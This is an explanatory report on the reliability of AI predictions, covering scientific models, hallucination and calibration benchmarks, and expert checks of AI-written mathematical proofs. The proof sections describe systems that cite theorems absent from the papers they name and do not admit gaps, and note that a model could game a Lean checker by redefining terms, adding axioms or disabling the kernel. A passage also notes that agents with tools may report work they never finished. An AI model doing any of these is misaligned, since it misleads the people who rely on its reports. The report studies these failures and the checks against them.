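The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which progressively prevents it from binding to its protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their simulations, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, and a second methyl group reduced this to 6%. Chai-1 therefore seems to have moved the glucose too early. Boltz-1 responded too late and still placed glucose with five methyl groups near its original site.

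### Accuracy and confidence on new complexes

Drug designers rarely alter 11 amino acids at once, so they may care more about new but natural complexes. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 of these in a benchmark called Runs N' Poses. All became public after September 2021, when the four tested models' training data ended.

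They scored each complex from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the closest training example. The score is the percentage of the pocket that lines up with the training pocket, multiplied by a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the two ligands overlap in shape and chemistry. All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models*, a trade article, puts their success rate at about 20% for the most novel ligand positions.

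Another test suggests that the unfamiliar complexes are not simply harder. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a physics-based program the true shape of the protein, it placed ligands about equally well at every level of similarity to the training complexes. They also copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex. On familiar complexes, this did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 when they judged both methods by the best of 25 attempts.

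Two more years of training data, with over 25,000 new entries, did not noticeably help a newer model, Boltz-2, on unfamiliar complexes. The extra data mainly made more of the test complexes familiar. The models did somewhat better on ligands that appear in many different proteins, so more varied data might help more than a larger amount of similar data. The problem is easy to miss on standard benchmarks, because 87% of the complexes in one popular set have a similarity to the training data above 50.

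Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the models' confidence fell when their accuracy did by finding the confidence cutoff that best separated each model's right predictions from its wrong ones. The cutoff ranged from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix, so the same score means different things in different models. They then applied each cutoff to sets of predictions that were half right and half wrong, where guessing would classify 50% correctly. Boltz-1's cutoff classified 70–90% correctly, and the others stayed below 75%. These rates showed no clear decline on unfamiliar complexes.

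The confidence scores therefore contain some warning, but testing on half-and-half sets hides a problem. Suppose a cutoff accepts 75% of right predictions and 25% of wrong ones at every level of similarity. If 80% of predictions on familiar complexes are right, the share of accepted predictions that are right is

(0.80 × 0.75) / (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25) = 92%

If only 20% are right on unfamiliar complexes, it is

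(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 43%

The same cutoff goes from trustworthy to worse than a coin toss, even though it separates right from wrong equally well in both cases.

### Materials that seem too soft

A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them, in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) tests three general-purpose potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on surfaces, crystal defects, mixtures of elements in one crystal, and atoms moving through a solid. All three underestimated energies and forces in these tests.

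Near its resting position, an atom behaves roughly like a weight on a spring. If it moves a distance x, its energy rises by ½kx² and the force pulling it back is kx, where k is the stiffness. The potentials underestimated k. According to the paper, this was because the training data came mostly from arrangements near equilibrium, where x is small and an error in k has little effect. For example, if the true k is 10 electronvolts per square ångström and the predicted k is 8, the predicted energy is only 0.0004 electronvolts too low at x = 0.02 ångströms, but 0.25 electronvolts too low at x = 0.5. This is another case of underspecification, since a soft spring and a stiff one fit the training data almost equally well.

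Fine-tuning with a single additional data point was enough to correct the softening effectively. In the spring example, one quantum calculation at x = 0.5 would give a force of 5 where the potential predicts 4. Multiplying the potential's other predicted forces by 1.25 would then correct them as well. This works because the errors all go in the same direction and have a common cause. It wouldn't work for the co-folding models, whose errors differ from one complex to the next.

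These potentials had trouble with mixtures like the metallurgist's five-metal alloy. If a potential underestimates the energy of the alloy more than that of competing compounds, the alloy will look more stable than it is. A few quantum calculations on similar mixtures could reveal this error before anyone makes the alloy.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

A medical model can fail on ordinary patients when used at a new hospital. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model it sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, measured 0.63 over about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the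 patients who developed sepsis. These figures describe an old version, as Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

### The applicability domain

Chemists who use models to predict whether a substance is toxic define each model's applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which they consider its predictions reliable. In 2004 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for validating such models for regulatory use. A model should have a defined quantity to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined applicability domain, suitable measures of fit and predictive accuracy, and, if possible, a mechanistic explanation.

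One way to define the domain is by distance. The developer describes each chemical with numbers, such as its size and how readily it dissolves in fat, and puts them on a common scale. For each training chemical, the developer then finds the distance to its nearest neighbour in the training set. If these distances have a mean d̄ and a standard deviation s, a new chemical is inside the domain when its own nearest training chemical is no further away than

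d̄ + Zs

where Z sets how strict the rule is. With d̄ = 0.40, s = 0.20 and Z = 0.5, the limit is 0.50. A new chemical at (1.0, 2.0) whose nearest training chemical is at (0.8, 1.7) has a distance of √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36, so it is inside. One at (3.0, 2.5) whose nearest training chemical is at (1.8, 2.0) has a distance of √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.30, so it is outside, and the developer should not rely on the prediction. This limit is strict. If the distances followed a normal distribution, about 31% of the training chemicals would themselves be further than 0.50 from their nearest neighbour.

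The rule only works if the distance reflects what determines the answer. The proteins that Masters and colleagues altered would be very close to the originals by most measures of sequence, yet the ligand no longer fits. Škrinjar and colleagues found the opposite problem with a common cutoff, which treats proteins as new if their sequences are less than 40% identical. Many such proteins have the same pocket as a training example and bind ligands in the same way. If distance were measured by pressure alone, a Category 5 cyclone would seem close to FourCastNet's training data, because that data includes storms outside the tropics with similar pressures. In each case, choosing a good distance requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

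It is hard to use distance from the training data to decide whether a question is inside a general language model's domain, even where the training data are public. A question about a five-metal alloy reads much like one about a two-metal alloy, so a distance based on the text could put both inside the domain.

### The context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposes to judge a model by its context of use, which is the specific role the model has in answering a specific question. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft from January 2025, covers models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, so a model used only to suggest candidate molecules would fall outside it.

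The FDA's draft guidance sets out seven steps for assessing whether a model's output is credible for a particular use, according to JD Supra's *FDA Issues New Recommendations on Use of AI for Medical Devices*. A company starts by defining the question and ends by deciding whether the model is adequate for it. The assessment depends on the risk, which in turn depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. For example, a model whose output alone determines which trial participants can go home without monitoring would need stronger evidence than one whose output a doctor checks against blood tests.

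If the evidence is too weak, the company can rely on the model less, add evidence or controls, change the approach or narrow the question, according to IntuitionLabs. In April 2026, IntuitionLabs still described the guidance as a non-binding draft.

A distance rule and a context of use address different risks. Even when a chemical is inside a toxicity model's domain, a decision about it may be too important to rest on the model alone. A weak model may be good enough for a decision that is easy to reverse, such as which alloys to test first.

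## Benchmark surveys of confidence and abstention in current models

Outsiders usually can't measure how far a question is from a general language model's training data, so benchmark designers use difficulty as a substitute. They collect questions that even the best models often can't answer, then record whether each model answers incorrectly or abstains. These surveys cover the models people use, often within days of release, but they don't show why one model guesses where another abstains.

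### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, and people reviewed them. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools.

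A second model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If C, W, P and A are the numbers of responses in these four groups and N is their total, then

accuracy = C / N

hallucination rate = W / (W + P + A)

index = 100 × (C − W) / N

The index, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* renames the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, so the break-even confidence is 50%. A model scores 0 if it answers "I don't know" every time or is wrong as often as it is right. The company's announcement of the index, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), justifies the penalty as Kalai and colleagues do, on the grounds that guessing would otherwise raise a model's score.

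### What the hallucination rate measures

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 70% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 70% of those questions and abstained or answered in part on the rest. It doesn't mean that 70% of all the model's answers are false.

The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, and reports a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those figures can't both be true under that definition. The correct definition is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. For every 100 questions, the model didn't answer 46 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40. It was right on 57% of the questions it answered.

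To find the share of a model's answers that are right, which is what a user usually wants to know, let a be its accuracy and h its hallucination rate. Leaving out partial answers,

share of answers that are right = a / (a + h(1 − a))

### Two models with the same score

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. On 1 November, it listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of questions right and a net score of 46, so the model must have answered about 22% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

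Fable had the third-highest net score, 46, and Argon was not in the top three. With a 4% hallucination rate, Argon's accuracy therefore can't be much above 48%. Secondary reports put it at 48.3%, which would make the two models' net scores almost identical.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 68 | 48 |
| Wrong | 22 | 2 |
| Partial or no answer | 10 | 50 |
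| Net score | 46 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | about 70% | 4% |
| Share of answers that are right | 76% | 96% |

About one in four of Fable's answers is wrong, compared with about one in 25 of Argon's. Argon's accuracy figure is second-hand, but the conclusion about Argon hardly depends on it. With a 4% hallucination rate, 91% of its answers would be right even if its accuracy were only 30%.

Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer loses λ times as many points as a right one earns, Fable scores 68 − 22λ and Argon 48 − 2λ. The scores are equal at λ = 1, the penalty that Artificial Analysis uses. With no penalty, Fable leads 68 to 48. With a penalty of 3, which suits a user who wants answers only when they are at least 75% likely to be right, Argon leads 42 to 2. Fable would be more useful to a metallurgist looking for ideas to check in a handbook,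 but Argon would be much safer for one who intends to act on the answer without checking it, although it would decline about half the questions.

If Fable's confidence were reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the metallurgist could discard its low-confidence answers and get close to Argon's reliability. To match Argon in the table, this filter would have to keep 48 of Fable's 68 right answers and only 2 of its 22 wrong ones. The benchmark can't show whether that is possible, because it records whether a model answered but not how confident it was.

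### When a right answer makes a score worse

The hallucination rate can rise without any new errors. If Fable had correctly answered one of the ten questions in the table that it didn't fully answer, it would still have 22 wrong answers, but out of 31 questions it didn't get right instead of 32. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%.

This affects a widely quoted ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. In the example, the extra right answer adds 0.10 points through accuracy and subtracts 0.11 through the hallucination rate, so the index falls very slightly. The loss is too small to matter in practice, but a developer who trained a model to do well on the index would have no reason to make it answer the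 last few questions it knew.

Argon compares better with Fable under the same weights than on the net score. Argon's results contribute about 9.6 of the 15 available points, and Fable's contribute about 8.4.

An update to one model shows how these measures can differ. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the first version of the benchmark, up from 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. But the share of all questions answered wrongly rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%, and accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. The newer model answered about 3.6 more questions in every 100 and got about as many of these right as wrong. The index breaks even at that ratio, so it stayed level.

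### How quickly the results change

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Days later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points despite a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By 24 April 2026, the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 57%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By 5 September, Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5.1 at 67% accuracy, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest index score, at 44. On 1 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the new version of the benchmark with 54.

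Most of the gain in net score from Google's Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon seems to come from fewer wrong answers rather than more correct ones. A model with net score s (as a fraction) and hallucination rate h has an accuracy of (s + h)/(1 + h). By this formula, Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of questions correctly and about 40% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a hallucination rate of 11%, answered 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but an easier test is unlikely to explain the gain, since most models score lower on the new set.

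Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream benchmarks to penalise errors, and Artificial Analysis did this when it added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index in January 2026. It is unclear whether that caused the improvement, because Google has not shown what changed in its training, and over the same period Anthropic released a model that guesses more often than its predecessor. The results do show that a commercial model can answer many questions correctly and still decline most of those it would get wrong. The 2025 results could not show this, because the models that answered the most questions correctly were also among the readiest to guess.

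A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself to show that a model is reliable. In September, the lowest listed rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters. Such a small model can't know most of the answers, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question.

Rankings also go out of date within weeks. On 1 September, GPT-5.6 Sol was the highest-placed OpenAI model in Artificial Analysis's comparison of overall scores. Four days later, GPT-6 Astra led the AA-Omniscience index. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis (2026) was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the November comparison of Fable and Argon does not include.

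### Changes to the test itself

Some scores change because the test has changed. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that most models now answered correctly, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones, and fixed others that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Most models lost points, but Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46 although the model hadn't changed.

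Artificial Analysis has also changed the grader for AA-Omniscience, using at least three models so far, most recently GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings with that month's update, which also covered other tests. This single OpenAI model now grades every developer's answers, whereas for some other benchmarks Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different developers to reduce any bias towards a judge's own model family. Such bias is less of a concern with short factual answers than with essays, but it is still possible.

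Small grading mistakes matter most for the models with the lowest error rates. About 4% of Argon's answers are graded as wrong. If the answer key or the grader wrongly marked 1% of its answers as incorrect, those mistakes would account for about a quarter of its apparent errors. The same number of mistakes would make up only a small share of Fable's.

There is also ordinary sampling error. With c the share of questions right and w the share wrong, the standard error of the net score is

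100 × √((c + w − (c − w)²) / N)

For Fable on 3,000 questions, this is about 1.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 48, and its lead over Fable's 46 could easily be due to chance. Carbon's six-point lead over Opus 5.5 is probably too large for that.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. When it launched version 1.1, the scores of 86 models on the two parts had a correlation of 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, so the public questions represent the private ones well. This close match is not yet evidence that developers don't train on the public questions, because those had only just been released. A gap that appeared later would be a warning sign of such training.

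### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

AA-Omniscience measures whether a model answers or abstains. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, also measures how confident the model is. Models are prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

The two organisations describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which Nature published in January 2026. Their measure of calibration is a relative of ECE that squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root:

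RMS calibration error = √( Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² )

"Humanity's Last Exam" reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is never smaller than expected calibration error (ECE) on the same bins and gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. GPT-4o (2024) answered 2.7% of the exam's questions correctly, with a calibration error of 89%. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) answered 8.5% correctly, with an error of 73%. On the exam's public leaderboard in late 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 25% and an error of 50%.

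These models were clearly overconfident on the exam, but the exam exaggerates the problem because its organisers accepted only questions that leading models of the time had answered wrongly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence on each of 1,000 candidate questions and gets 800 right. If the organisers discard those 800, the exam consists of the 200 it got wrong, and its calibration error there is 80 points. The filtering also affects models that weren't used in it, though less, because different models tend to fail on the same questions.

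The improvement over time is also partly a result of rising accuracy. A model that claims 100% confidence on every question has a calibration error of 100% minus its accuracy, so its error falls as its accuracy rises, even though its confidence never changes. Such a model would have an error of 97% at GPT-4o's accuracy and 75% at GPT-5's. Higher accuracy alone could therefore explain more than half of the drop in measured error from GPT-4o's 89% to GPT-5's 50%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.1's accuracy at 59.1% on the text-only questions. At that accuracy, a model that was always certain would have an error of only 41%, lower than GPT-5's.

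The exam's official grading prompt, which Artificial Analysis also uses, tells the judge to record 100% confidence when a response contains no percentage. A model that writes only "I don't know" is therefore graded as wrong and completely certain. If a model did this on 10% of questions, gave no other answer at 100%, and was perfectly calibrated on the rest, its ECE would be 0.10 and its RMS calibration error would be √0.1, or about 32%. Comparisons of cautious models on this exam should start with a count of the responses that give no percentage.

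### Too sure on hard questions, too doubtful on easy ones

An exam of only hard questions can't show how confident a model is on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, whose age-at-death task appeared earlier as a way to isolate difficulty, studied both easy and hard questions. They preregistered their study, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

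The models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but they were underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long known the same pattern in people as the hard–easy effect.

The pattern appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's average confidence is 50% plus 0.4 times its accuracy. On tasks where it is right 20% of the time, its confidence is 58%, which is 38 points too high. On tasks where it is right 95% of the time, its confidence is 88%, which is 7 points too low. Its confidence matches its accuracy at about 83%. Over a mixture of easy and hard tasks, such a model is overconfident on average, although it is underconfident on some tasks.

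The selection that distorts Humanity's Last Exam can produce the same pattern artificially. If researchers call questions hard because models got them wrong, even a calibrated model will look overconfident on those questions and underconfident on the rest. The age-at-death task avoids this because the allowed margin sets the difficulty before any model answers.

The metallurgist therefore can't correct a model's confidence by a fixed amount. Subtracting 38 points from the invented model's confidence would make it accurate on the hard tasks, but the model would then report 50% confidence on the easy ones, where it is right 95% of the time. The right correction depends on how hard the question is for the model, which nobody knows for a new alloy. As with the probes that did worse than random numbers, overconfidence on an unfamiliar subject may come more from the difficulty of the questions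 than from the change of subject.

### From obscure facts to new alloys

People know the answers to the questions in these surveys, even when a model doesn't. When a model misses a question, an outsider can't tell whether the fact was absent from the training data or appeared too rarely for the model to learn it.

AA-Omniscience mainly tests recall. When Argon declines to give an obscure fact, it has in some sense recognised that it can't retrieve it. But no model can retrieve the stability of a five-metal alloy nobody has made, so it has to work the answer out. It might recall every relevant principle correctly and still combine them incorrectly. A model that is good at noticing missing facts may not notice a bad inference, and a 4% hallucination rate on recall doesn't measure how often it misses one.

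HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, separates reasoning from knowledge better. It has 500 questions that need reasoning and 500 that need knowledge. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy on each half, and comparing calibration between them would be a useful next step.

A model's average score over 42 topics may also be a poor predictor of how it performs on one of them. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score, but xAI's Grok 4 did best in science, engineering and mathematics. The metallurgist would do better to check the scores for that domain before choosing a model, though these also cover many subjects besides alloys.

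Most people now use models with tools, which these tests exclude. A model with a search engine could look up a phase diagram it couldn't recall, so its error rate on factual questions might be much lower than its score suggests. But a model still needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer who asks about "MCP", the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't recognize the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Models with tools can also make a different kind of false claim, by reporting work they never finished.

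Finally, the model that answers may not be the one the user chose. Anthropic sends some of the Fable requests flagged by its safety filters to a different Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, another model answered about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam. For Fable 5.1, other models produced about 4% of the output. Fable's scores therefore partly reflect other models' answers. Because the filters target potentially harmful chemistry, a metallurgist is more likely than most users to get an answer from another model.

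## Case reports: research claims by AI systems and what checking found

Benchmark designers can grade thousands of responses because they know the answers. When an AI system claims a new result, an expert has to examine the argument itself, which can take days. Most of the well-documented cases come from mathematics, where a claim is a theorem and the evidence for it is a proof. In a few, researchers also counted the failed attempts, which makes it possible to estimate how often the systems were right.

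### Ten problems from unpublished research

In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten problems from their own mathematical research. They had solved the problems but not published the proofs, so a model couldn't have learned the answers from its training data. For a week in February, anyone could try the problems with any AI system.

OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. After feedback from experts, it judged that at least five had a high chance of being correct, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026). It had initially thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right, but later concluded it was wrong. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together solved "maybe eight" of the ten, but also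 produced thousands of pages of garbage. The organisers didn't grade the solutions, and according to Nature, nobody could independently check whether people had helped the models. The February round gives a rough idea of what the best attempts achieved, but doesn't show how often an attempt was right.

In a second round in June, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used alone. The others were harnesses, programs that call publicly available models many times to work on one problem. Thirty experts refereed the proofs, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or if its errors were so easy to fix that the corrections would not need review.

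| System | Proofs | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system, but only 17 of the 39 proofs passed. The pass rate is closer to what a user would get from one attempt with one system, because getting seven solutions depends on having experts to pick out the good proofs. A software fault corrupted at least four of Momus's calls and probably worsened its results. ProofCouncil has only nine proofs because of a technical failure on problem 6.

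The systems did best on problems that resembled published work. Problem 2 was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently published, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof. None made substantial progress on problem 4, in metric geometry. Resemblance to earlier work doesn't explain all the results, though, because ProofCouncil found a new argument for problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation. The argument impressed the referees, and one of its intermediate results was stronger than the corresponding one in the human solution.

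### What the wrong proofs looked like

The referees often found that a proof handled routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper doesn't contain it. The theorem was essentially the one the model had to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial.

Its error on problem 5 was harder to see. It cited a real result that holds for almost every starting state (the exceptions have probability zero) but applied it to all of them. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error hard to locate. A metallurgist who checked only that the cited paper existed and was about the right subject would not have caught it.

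Comparing answers from two systems may not expose errors either. On problem 3, about weighted sums of random events, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both relied on a similar pair of unproved lemmas. Both cited published papers for the lemmas, but the papers didn't contain them, and the referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. The errors were probably so similar because the harness uses ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model. Agreement between two systems with the same base model is weak evidence that either is right, as is agreement between repeated answers from one model.

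In their summaries, the editors mention an admission of failure or incompleteness in only six of the 22 proofs that didn't pass, and in none of the five from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. But OpenAI's prompt instructed that model not to return until it had a complete proof, which left little room for abstaining. ProofCouncil made clear that it had not proved the main result on problem 4, and the UCLA harness acknowledged a gap on problem 5. Both harnesses mainly use the same model. So whether a user gets a warning seems to depend on the instructions and the surrounding software as well as the model.

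### What a Lean proof certifies

Expert referees are scarce, and they can miss errors. Lean is a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A human or AI writes a formal statement of the theorem, mostly using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib, and then a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, even if the proof is thousands of lines long and nobody understands it.

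The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. For example, "Every five-metal alloy that meets conditions A and B is stable" is true but useless to a metallurgist if no alloy meets both conditions.

Real mathematical questions can also be ambiguous. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős that uses the term "density", which means roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. The term has several formal definitions. An AI system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the question is still open under a third. Lean can confirm both results, but a mathematician has to decide which, if either, answers Erdős's question.

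A Lean certificate covers only the formal statement. GPT-6 Astra refuted another of Erdős's conjectures by proving that a function with certain properties exists. Its argument also seems to show how fast the function can grow, but the formal statement doesn't include the growth rate, so anyone who wants to use the rate has to check that part of the argument in the ordinary way.

A model can also try to get a bad proof accepted. It could redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, add the theorem as an axiom, or turn off the kernel check. Comparator, a checking program from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against these tricks. It compares the submission with a trusted copy of the statement, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The protection depends on that copy, so someone other than the model should write or at least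 review it.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published what it said was a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It included a written proof and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two proofs don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is probably true, but the Lean proof is no evidence that the steps in the written proof are correct.

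### Sixty-eight open problems

In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed. The search was useful, but none of the ten solutions was new.

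Later claims were much stronger, but as evidence they still had some of the same weaknesses. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Outsiders often don't know how many problems a model attempted, how much the attempts cost, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

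Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom designed their test to avoid these problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his site, judging that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 of computation and 72 hours. An attempt succeeded only if it produced a proof or disproof that Comparator accepted.

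GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. This difference alone could be due to chance, because a model that averages two successes in 68 attempts will score zero about 13% of the time. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence, because Astra resolved one of the two conjectures in all six of its runs and the other in all four, while each of the other models failed on both.

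With larger budgets and different settings, Astra resolved three more conjectures, one in two of four attempts and the other two in one of three attempts each. It completed another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures without resolving any. The 3% score is therefore an average over a couple of problems that Astra solves every time, a few that it sometimes solves, and many that it may have almost no chance of solving at this cost. A user with a particular problem can't tell from the average which group it belongs to.

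The 66 failures in the main test didn't produce any false theorems. On each of them, Astra used up its budget without finding a proof that passed the check. It solved only 3% of the problems, but every result that reached the reader was correct because Comparator withheld any proof that failed the check.

The score may also underestimate Astra's mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument and still reach the spending limit while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument depends on standard results that Mathlib doesn't include. Adamczewski and Bloom also didn't count one conjecture that Astra resolved in the main run, because the $405 cost exceeded the limit.

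Other tests of open problems use weaker checks. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the HorizonMath benchmark, which accepts some proposed formulas if they match a known number to many decimal places. Its designers say such formulas are best regarded as conjectures until somebody proves them. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems because the programs that checked the answers weren't good enough at recognising correct solutions.

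### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) doesn't give a success rate, because some of the published results may be wrong, OpenAI may have left out correct but minor ones, and a family may cover more than one of the original problems. It's also unclear who chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them and suspected that the model had posed them itself.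 A model that can choose its own problems may choose ones it can solve, so its success rate would be weak evidence of how well it solves other people's.

Problems with the manuscripts emerged within a day. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims or hypotheses, and update a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

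The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722. This figure can't be used as an error rate, because it counts only the problems that people found soon after publication, and some of the revisions may have been minor. The withdrawals also show that errors can spread from one manuscript to others that use its results. Manuscripts linked in this way aren't independent claims, and a single error may invalidate a large group of them.

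About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

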